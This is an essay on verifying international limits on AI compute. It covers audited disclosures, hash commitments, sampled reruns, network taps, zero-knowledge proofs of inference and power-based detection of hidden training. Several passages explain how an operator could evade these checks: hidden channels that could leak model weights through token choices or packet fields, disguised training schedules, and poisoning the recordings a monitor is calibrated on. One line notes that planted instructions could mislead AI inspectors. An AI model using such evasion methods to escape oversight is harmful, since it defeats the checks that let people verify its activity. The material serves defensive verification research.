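Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish a breakdown of its compute totals every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not class as capabilities work. In their illustration, a company that isn't pacing spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities and 19 percent on customers. With pacing, those figures become 20 and 51 percent. In a blog post of the same name, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from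 January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by a year.

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish them where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial reports, because executives who are liable for a number tend to check it. But they don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent under that pressure, though they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

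If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the equivalent in the example hall is 600 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly twice the draft treaty's limit for a single run. With a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, the same error means the true share could be 21 percent. An audit this accurate would probably still slow a company down, but it could miss an entire banned training run.

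### Fixing the records before the check

No verifier can examine every entry, so it will check a sample. An operator that learns which entries are in the sample, and can still edit its records, will correct those and leave the others false. The operator therefore has to commit to all its records before the verifier chooses the sample.

The operator can commit to its records without showing them to anybody. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The operator gives the verifier the fingerprints as it goes along. If the verifier later asks for a record, the operator hands over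 the file, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the fingerprint it received earlier.

Short records need extra protection. If a field can only contain "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matches. So the operator adds a long random number r to each record and commits to

c = H(record, r)

where H is the hash function. The operator keeps r secret until it has to open the record. It can also hash the strings together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single string covers the whole log. With a million entries, about 20 intermediate strings are enough to prove that a given entry belongs to the log, so the operator need not reveal the other 999,999.

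Suppose false entries cover a third of the hall's chip-hours, enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The verifier draws ten entries at random, with each entry's chance of being drawn proportional to its chip-hours, so the operator gains nothing by splitting a false entry into many small ones. If the operator has already committed to its records, the chance that all ten draws miss is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2 percent. If the operator learns the draws first and can still rewrite its records, the chance is close to 100 percent. Smaller violations need more draws. For a run that takes 3 percent of the chips, ten draws would probably miss, while a hundred would find a false entry about 95 percent of the time. These figures assume the verifier recognises any false entry it draws.

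The economists Gans and Holden (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, which models AI agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. Rare random audits are enough to deter these agents if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and the agents cannot learn in advance what the auditor will check. Commitments help to meet both conditions in a data hall. The result only partly applies to states, because a company that trains an agent can make its penalties as large as it likes, and nobody has that power over a state.

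The operator must also keep the files behind the fingerprints, because a fingerprint is useless without its file. The text in the sample entry takes up about 3 terabytes, which is easy to store. The agreement should treat a lost file as a violation, because otherwise operators will deliberately lose files they don't want inspected.

The operator does not have to reveal most of its secrets. The verifier receives serial numbers, times, categories and fingerprints, and cannot reconstruct a model or a conversation from them. Under Cankaya's sample rules for training, developers would similarly commit to every checkpoint, and the training data behind it, with at least one independent body, without revealing them. The operator has to open only the few records in the sample, and can do so under the same confidential conditions as a rerun.

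### False entries and missing entries

A commitment stops the operator from changing its account, but the account may have been false from the start. The operator may have recorded a training job as serving customers, which breaches claim 1A, or left it out of the log, which breaches claim 2A. Lifland divides an auditor's work in the same way.

The verifier can pick out a false entry and test it by asking for the model, code and data, rerunning part of the job, and checking whether it produces the recorded outputs.

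If the operator leaves a job out of the log, sampling the log will never find it. The verifier has to check whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. Because the seal fixes the number of chips, an operator that omits a job has to explain the unaccounted time. The easiest explanation is that the chips were idle. Idle time makes up 7 percent of the total in Dean and Larsen's illustration, for ordinary reasons such as spare chips, repairs and new racks that are not yet running. In the example hall, that is 700 chips, which could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 41 days, so the verifier needs evidence that they were idle.

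## Checking that declared work was really done

Rerunning a declared job, called recomputation, is the main way to test claim 1A, that the operator has described its declared uses accurately. If the same model gives a different answer to the same request, either the entry is false or there was a technical error.

Researchers first developed this kind of check for training. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The operator matches each copy of weights that a chip has saved to a point in a transcript. Inspectors then start from the checkpoint just before that point, repeat the training steps, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights. They rerun only short stretches, so the check takes much less computation than the training did.

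Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data had produced a particular model. Repeating the whole training run would settle the matter, but it would take as much computation as the original. Their test takes less, and relies on the fact that a model in training briefly memorizes its most recent examples. A checkpoint should therefore predict the data declared for the preceding stretch of training slightly better than data not yet used. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else.

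Much of the work since then has gone into inference, which is easier to rerun.

### What a matching rerun shows

A log entry is faithful if the declared job really produces the recorded result. It is unique if no other job, including one that needs less compute, could have produced the same result. Rerunning the declared job tests only whether the entry is faithful.

In the sample entry from the example hall, 640 chips served 770 billion tokens in two weeks. If the operator had better software than it declared, 320 chips could have done all of this while the other 320 spent the two weeks training. Those 320 would have performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well above the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Every request and answer in the record would be genuine, so every rerun would match, even though half of the declared chip-hours went to training. An operator could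 also invent thousands of customers who all send the same request, compute the answer once, and claim the chip-hours for computing it thousands of times.

Cankaya calls the missing property collision resistance, a term from the study of hash functions, meaning that two different workloads should not leave the same evidence. Ideally, the evidence would identify every forward pass (one trip through the model's layers) and show which hardware performed it and when. The text of the answers isn't enough, because slightly different jobs can produce the same text. Cankaya suggests that the operator also record a compressed sample of the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, because a different model would have great difficulty producing the same ones. The verifier can also send a fresh random number while the job is running and require the operator to mix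 it into the sample, so that copying a sample from an earlier job would not work.

Activations show which model processed which text, but not that 320 chips could have done the work declared for 640. To detect that, the verifier needs an estimate of how much chip time the declared work required.

### From the network cable to a verdict

Cankaya's system is the most complete design so far for collecting such evidence and checking it. It assumes two rival states, neither of which trusts the other's electronics. Its principle is to record everything and examine a small random sample later. The design is still a working draft, which Cankaya published partly to invite corrections, and nobody has built the full system.

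The recording is done by network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. Cankaya puts them on the links that carry requests and answers to and from a group of chips. They provide evidence about workloads, and the links can carry as much data as before. The process has seven steps:

1. A request arrives at the servers and the answer leaves, mixed with administrators' logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes all of it in groups of packets, without interpreting any of it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
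2. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator the same signal that the verifier receives. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data, with a manifest that shows which hashes belong to which request, answer or file.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated facility inside the operator's data centre.
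5. The operator feeds the facility the originals and the details needed for a rerun. If an original is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
6. At least three sets of computers rerun the job separately. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each set checks whether the job gives the recorded output and whether it obeyed the rules.
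7. The facility releases a verdict only if the computers agree. If they found no problem, the verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

The taps improve on an operator's commitments to its own log because they fingerprint traffic as it passes. An answer that the operator invents afterwards will not match the fingerprint of anything that left the servers.

The facility seal is also useful here. Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite. Guards, cameras and inspections have to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps and that nobody rewires the taps or swaps the computers in the isolated facility. Without a guarded boundary, the verifier would have an accurate record of the traffic on only some of the cables.

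The operator worries most about the isolated facility, because computers that the verifier controls handle weights and customers' conversations there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three server racks, which would make it practical to guard much more strictly than a whole data centre. A malicious computer could still leak one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose, since a missing verdict also conveys information. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

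The verifier may not trust the fast AI chips it needs to rerun large models. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise them. This computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return that output and has to do the calculation.

Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, but judging whether somebody used it for a forbidden purpose takes interpretation. Cankaya would leave much of this judgment to AI inspectors that read the records inside the facility. One existing protocol, *Agentic Witnessing*, limits such an inspector to answering true, false, unsure or error. The inspectors would have to resist instructions planted in the text to mislead them. Cheating could also be caught later, because the verifier can recheck old records with better software for as long as the operator has to keep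 them.

#### The gateway at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the recording device in more detail. Their Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the data centre, for example where the outside network's encryption ends.

An ordinary tap would leave gaps in the evidence. Network packets have headers, which carry addressing information, and some header fields can hold almost any value. An operator could hide data in those fields, or in the timing of the packets, while the hashed contents looked innocent. The gateway therefore overwrites the free fields with random numbers. It also delays packets, by about 10 milliseconds in one example, and releases them on a fixed schedule.

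If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Engineers have already built most of its components for use in stock exchanges and military networks, but the whole design still needs to be tested in hardware.

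Services that stream their answers wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. The tap fingerprints this formatting along with the text of the conversations, so the operator has to store both unless its software can reproduce the formatting exactly. If half of the 770 billion tokens in the sample entry were answers, the traffic would come to about 77 terabytes, compared with 3 terabytes for the text alone. Storing 77 terabytes is still manageable.

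A gateway at the boundary records only what enters and leaves. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the results of secret workloads harder to get out but does not directly prevent the workloads themselves. A training run whose results stay inside the facility would hardly appear in the record.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

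P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 percent of the records are false, the verifier needs about 300 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000. In general, if a small fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/f checks.

In the example hall, each size of secret training run corresponds to a value of f. The table applies if the operator spreads the run over 90 days and logs it as something else, and if each record's chance of selection is proportional to its chip time.

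| Secret run, logged as other work | Share of the hall's work | Checks for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 32 percent | 8 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned by the draft treaty above this) | 3.2 percent | 92 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (approval required above this) | 0.032 percent | about 9,300 |

Finding a 1 percent violation takes 300 checks in a hall of any size, because the formula does not include the hall's size. But a run of a given size is a smaller share of the work in a bigger hall. With 100,000 chips, the 10<sup>24</sup> run would be 0.32 percent of the work, and finding it would take more than 900 checks.

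The checks take less computation when the operator records its work in smaller units. The sample entry covers 215,040 chip-hours, which is far too much to rerun in full. But at about 1,000 tokens per request, it consists of about 750 million requests, and the verifier can rerun a small sample of them. At the entry's rate of about 1,000 tokens per second per chip, rerunning 9,300 requests takes one chip less than three hours. Reruns in the isolated facility may be slower, but they would still use a small fraction of the entry's chip-hours. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

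If a check exposes only half of the false records it samples, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Plain reruns would not expose the split between 320 serving chips and 320 training chips, however many the verifier ran, because each rerun would match the record.

False alarms are also a problem. If one honest record in 10,000 fails for technical reasons, 9,300 checks per quarter will produce about one false alarm. Cankaya points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it, which might be cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the checks lose much of their deterrent effect, and if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. One obvious step is to check more records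 from the same chips and the same hours, which would normally match if the fault was random.

Checking the log cannot reveal a job that was never entered in it. Taps narrow this gap because the verifier can sample traffic that its own device recorded and may find some that no log entry explains, but they don't help with a job that sends almost nothing across the boundary.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

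AI chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

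A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and because the chips round as they add, the order of addition slightly changes the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size, which is how many requests the chips process together. These tiny differences can change the text. A model scores every possible next token, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide between them. The rest of the text may then differ, because the model chooses each token based on those before it.

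One remedy is to make all machines add numbers in the same order. Cankaya describes Verde, a system that gets identical results from several kinds of NVIDIA GPU by controlling the order of operations and using higher-precision numbers. The higher precision slows computation. Software whose results don't depend on the batch size may slow it less. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published work on this in September 2025. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software for its V4 model, supposedly with little loss of performance, according to Cankaya and colleagues. That suggests reproducible inference is practical for a large commercial service.

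The second approach is to tolerate small differences and test whether they are plausible. An ordinary hash is unsuitable because any difference in the input changes it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a locality-sensitive hash of the activations, which gives similar fingerprints for similar numbers. It can detect unauthorised changes to a model without storing all the activations. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a given text is a plausible output of the declared model. The verifier already has the text, so the model can process all of it at once instead of generating it again token by token, which is faster.

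Any tolerance gives the operator some freedom, though. When two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can encode a hidden message in which one it picks. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) reduced this freedom by fixing in advance the random numbers used to select a chatbot's words. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The example hall has a twentieth as many chips, so at the same speed per chip, sending the model would take about seven weeks. Sending a page of research results would take less than a second.

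Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. The operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, other hardware can imitate the original order of addition and get the same result down to the last bit. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed, so it is unclear how slow it would be for a large model.

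If exact reproduction works at scale, rounding errors can help show whether a record is accurate. They depend on the batch size and on how the operator divided the model among chips, so a rerun based on a record that misstated either would produce different errors. The operator in the earlier example would find it harder to claim that 640 chips had done the work of 320, because larger batches would leave different rounding errors. Checking these errors goes some way towards establishing uniqueness, which comparing the text alone cannot do.

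### Cryptographic proof instead of a rerun

The isolated facility exists because somebody has to rerun the job without learning the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could make it unnecessary. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a calculation has a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. In symbols, the operator proves that it knows some w for which

C(x, w) = y

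where C is a public calculation, x the public input, y the public output, and w the part that stays secret. For a language model, C is the procedure for running the model, x is the request, y is the answer, and w includes the weights.

Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback, to be adopted if they come to require little enough computation. They used to be far too slow for large models. ZKML, an early system, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with only 81 million parameters. Its successor, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 2.6 tokens per second.

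Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The operator first commits to a model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The operator can then prove that these weights produced a particular reply to a particular request. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and anyone who has the commitment can check it on an ordinary processor.

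The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on a single H100. That is over 40 times as fast as zkLLM, though on a newer chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

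Proving a reply still takes far more computation than producing it. Pogorelec gives the overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference across the test runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving everything the example hall did would therefore take at least 720,000 more chips. Random sampling makes even the 94-fold overhead manageable, because only the sampled requests need proofs. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 can prove about 9,300 full-length requests in a day, which is the number of checks needed to catch the 10<sup>22</sup> run in the table. The proofs would total about 175 gigabytes, and one machine could check them in two days.

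A more important limit is that a request and its reply in FlashProve can't exceed 1,024 tokens in total, or about two pages of text (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). AI agents often work with far more than that, and an operator could escape the check by logging its secret work as requests over the limit. FlashProve is a research prototype, so later versions may remove this limit.

The software also needs more scrutiny. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false statement can't pass. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. The program that generates the protocol's proofs hasn't been formally checked. That should worry the operator more than the verifier, because a faulty generator could leak secrets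 but can't get a false statement past a sound checker.

Using FlashProve to verify a treaty also raises a privacy problem. FlashProve was designed for customers who want to know which model answered them, and who have already seen the request and the reply. A treaty verifier hasn't seen the request and reply, and shouldn't see them. It would need a proof that also covered this text and linked it to the fingerprint from the tap, without revealing the text.

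Razzaq lists uses that Anthropic suggests, including one very close to the problem of the sealed hall, in which a regulator could confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof alone isn't enough to confirm this. It shows that a reply follows from the committed weights, but the operator generates the proof afterwards, possibly on different chips. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that an entry is faithful, though very weak evidence of what a given chip was doing at a given time.

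### Why training is harder to check

Recomputation began as a way to verify training, but verifying training is now well behind verifying inference, mainly because inference divides into small, independent pieces. To rerun a request, the verifier needs a little text and the weights, which are the same for every request. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so to rerun a step the verifier needs a checkpoint from just before it.

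Suppose the operator of the example hall declares a permitted run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which takes the whole hall 29 days and produces a model with 290 billion parameters. A checkpoint from which training can resume has to include the weights and some running averages, which together take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 3.5 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every hour divides the run into about 690 stretches and takes 2.4 petabytes of storage. Rerunning a stretch takes 10,000 chip-hours, the same as the original computation.

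If a third of the stretches were false, eight random checks would probably find one. The eight reruns would take 80,000 chip-hours, only about 1 percent of the run, but if each of the three parties had one rack of 72 comparable chips in the isolated facility, they would last about six and a half weeks. If only 1 percent of the stretches were false, the verifier would have to rerun about 240 of them, more than a third of the entire run, to be likely to find one. The operator could shorten the stretches by saving a checkpoint every minute, but it would then have to store about 145 petabytes.

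Rounding errors also cause more trouble in training than in inference, where they can accumulate only until the end of one answer. Each training step builds on the errors of the steps before it, so a rerun drifts from the original unless the arithmetic matches exactly. The verifier can allow for some drift, but a cheat can then hide small changes within that allowance.

Taps are also harder to install for training. For inference, Cankaya would draw the monitored perimeter around a pod of a few hundred chips, because the heavy traffic stays inside the pod and only requests, answers and some files cross the perimeter. In a large training run, the heavy traffic passes between thousands of chips, so either the perimeter must enclose the whole cluster or the taps must work on the extremely fast cables inside it. Cankaya thinks tapping those cables would probably require sampling the light in them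 at random. The engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating whether simple glass splitters work at such speeds.

Cryptographic proofs cannot yet verify large training runs. FlashProve covers only inference, and earlier systems could prove little more than the fine-tuning of small parts of a model. This may not matter much if the rule allows only inference, because an honest operator would have no training to declare. But if the rule caps the size of training runs, the verifier would have to rely on the operator's checkpoints and on reruns that take days each.

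## Finding work that was never declared

Reruns and network taps will probably miss a training run that the operator never logs and whose results stay in the hall. The verifier can still add up the work it has verified and see how much of the hall's capacity is unaccounted for.

Researchers call this compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as demonstrating that there are not enough chip-hours left for a violation. Over any period:

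unexplained compute ≤ capacity − verified work − verified idleness

A seal helps most here, because it makes the first term trustworthy. If the operator could bring in another 1,000 chips unnoticed, the verifier could account for every hour of the registered chips and still miss a training run. While the seal holds, the example hall of 10,000 chips has exactly 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and the operator has to explain all of them.

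### Why the account never balances exactly

Chip-hours are easy to count. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, and having inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Converting chip-hours into computation is harder. The manufacturer supplies the peak rate and might understate it to help the operator, so the verifier may want to test the chips against known ones. Utilisation is a bigger problem, since it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the workload, hardware and software.

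A verifier that has checked a job knows how much arithmetic the job required. To credit the operator with chip-hours, it has to assume a utilisation:

chip-hours credited = arithmetic in the job / (peak arithmetic per chip-hour × utilisation)

In the sample log entry, 640 chips served 770 billion tokens in 215,040 chip-hours. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the job required about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation, that takes 214,000 chip-hours, which is close to the logged figure. At 40 percent, it takes only 107,000, so 320 of the 640 chips could secretly be free for training.

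Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume declared work ran efficiently, so that an operator gains little by hiding its best software. But an honest operator may have good reasons to run at 20 percent efficiency, such as customers who want fast answers. If the verifier assumed twice that efficiency, the operator could not account for half its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, and helping less skilled operators reach that level.

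Even a small error in the verifier's estimate of how long declared work takes can leave room for an undeclared run. Suppose the operator declares 93 percent of the hall's chip-hours as work and 7 percent as idle. If it can do the declared work in 10 percent less time than the verifier believes, it frees 9.3 percent of the hall's chip-hours, enough for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run within a year.

The operator can also inflate the work it declares. It may claim to have run the same job more often than it did, which Baker and colleagues propose to counter by limiting near-duplicate jobs. It may declare a large model whose answers can be predicted with much less computation, which they propose to counter with reruns that reproduce the model's intermediate numbers. It may also submit code full of calculations that have no effect on the result, then skip those calculations. They consider this the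 hardest to catch. A compiler or an AI model that reads code could search for useless calculations, but no one has shown that this works against a skilled opponent.

Some of the hall's work may not be AI, since GPUs also run climate simulations and financial models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish these from training. The operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or save checkpoints of a simulation so the verifier can rerun parts of it.

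### How small the remainder has to be

At 40 percent utilisation, the example hall performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. If the verifier can account for 95 percent of that, the other 5 percent is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, too little for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run. At a site with 100,000 of the same chips, an unexplained 5 percent is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough for six such runs.

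So the verifier should start from the run it wants to rule out and work back to the share of capacity it can afford to leave unexplained. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold in this spirit, as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The tolerable share is the threshold divided by the site's capacity:

| Run to rule out within a year | Tolerable share, 10,000 chips | Tolerable share, 100,000 chips |
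|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 7.9 percent | 0.79 percent |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the draft treaty's ban) | 0.79 percent | 0.079 percent |

Accounting for 95 percent is not enough for the draft treaty even in the smaller hall, because the remainder is six times the limit. Shorter accounting periods don't solve this, because a run can continue from one quarter into the next. The remainder for 90 days is only about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the verifier has to carry it forward. The verifier also has to add up the remainders of different halls if those halls could work on one run together.

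The tolerable share shrinks as sites grow and algorithms improve. Suppose a site's capacity doubles every seven months, in line with the record for single sites, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given model each year. A verifier that could tolerate 7.9 percent this year could tolerate only 1.2 percent next year, so its methods would have to become more than six times as accurate to give the same assurance.

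The unexplained chips may also be more useful than their share suggests, because they could train on rollouts that the verified chips produce as permitted inference. More generally, Cankaya doubts that it will be enough to verify only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

### How much a power meter can rule out

Every operation costs energy, so a power meter might seem to give the total directly, without relying on the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation would be consistent with a given reading. The power a chip draws is

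P = rF + P<sub>0</sub>

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P<sub>0</sub> is overhead such as cooling and leakage. The verifier can read only P. The operator controls everything on the right-hand side, and r varies enormously. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, an operation cost between 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 8-bit multiplication of zeros, and 19.5, for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding numbers. The same amount of energy could therefore pay for 25 times as many operations.

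The verifier can narrow this range by checking which number format the declared work used. At 16 bits, an operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers in the calculation. A cheat can run the declared work on cheap numbers, let the verifier assume expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed either of two limits:

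- Energy: 2.14h + 0.26
- Time: 2(1 − h)

The 2.14 is the difference between 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules, divided by the 0.51 picojoules used by the hidden operation that needs the least energy. The 0.26 comes from 41 watts of uncertainty about the overhead. The time limit includes a 2 because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, then, the amount of hidden work the verifier cannot rule out is more than the chip could have done in the declared format if it had done nothing else.

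This worst case assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at once, which may not be achievable. When Kimpson and colleagues built a real cheating schedule with the same total energy as an honest run, it hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The bound also falls to 0.66 if the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as secret training of a frontier model probably would.

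The verifier can lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. But this works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, because the operator could otherwise save energy by running at a lower voltage. Nobody yet has a trustworthy way to observe the clock from outside, and without the clock speed the bound stays at about 1. The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier also assumes that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the pieces of a real language model the researchers measured, and that the chip was never cold and unloaded. If that figure held for the example hall, the hidden work could still come to about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. All the measurements come from A100s and their built-in sensors, so the figure for a whole hall is a guess, and probably an optimistic one.

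The calculation also affects the third term in the account, verified idleness. With no declared work, h is zero and the energy limit is still 0.26, so in the worst case a chip that appears to be idling could be doing about a quarter of its normal work. A verifier that wants to be sure spare chips are idle should have them switched off.

### The rhythm of a training run

A power meter that samples fast enough can also reveal a workload's pattern. In a large training run, the chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

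In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a single meter for a whole data centre. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The method needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

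They then tested eight disguises, and only one greatly weakened the method. In that one, the operator varies the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm breaks up. The strongest version hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In tests with a small language model, the strongest version also needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, and another version needed 267 percent more.

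That penalty is worse for the operator in a sealed hall, because the operator cannot add chips to compensate. With a 93 percent penalty, a 10<sup>25</sup> run on the whole example hall would take 56 days instead of 29, which gives the verifier more time to find it.

I would treat the detection rates as provisional, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and built the inference part of their simulation themselves. Other machinery with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. A battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, unless the verifier puts a second meter between the battery and the chips. If the rule permits some training, the permitted runs will produce the same rhythm.

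The size of the run also matters, because the tests covered only training that made up at least 20 percent of the AI load. A 10<sup>25</sup> run spread over 90 days would use about a third of the example hall, which is within that range, but a 10<sup>24</sup> run over the same period would use only 3 percent.

### Comparing chips with recordings of permitted work

Sensors on individual chips could find smaller runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, and also recorded 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier fitted to such recordings identified training with 97 percent accuracy, even for model families that were not in its examples. But detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent when a light form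 of fine-tuning was mixed with other work, a disguise that was also missing from the examples. A second test, which looked for each update to the weights, raised detection to at least 98 percent.

This kind of classifier depends on the verifier anticipating the operator's disguises. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which the verifier records only permitted work and raises an alarm when the chip does anything else.

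Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of how the current fluctuated in each. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted windows, then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. Neither step used recordings of training.

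It nevertheless flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised by alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular, adding padding, or limiting the chip's power.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when the model flagged three of five successive windows. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among the permitted inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

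#### When the reference recording is wrong

These results depend on good recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out something the operator is allowed to do, the verifier may discover the omission quickly. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

Other errors produce no warning. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but those used to fit the model did not. The model scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold was set above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

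An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the recordings that set the monitor's threshold. Just 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, were enough to make the monitor completely miss a run in which training and inference shared the chip. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a verifier that tested it only with ordinary training would believe that it worked.

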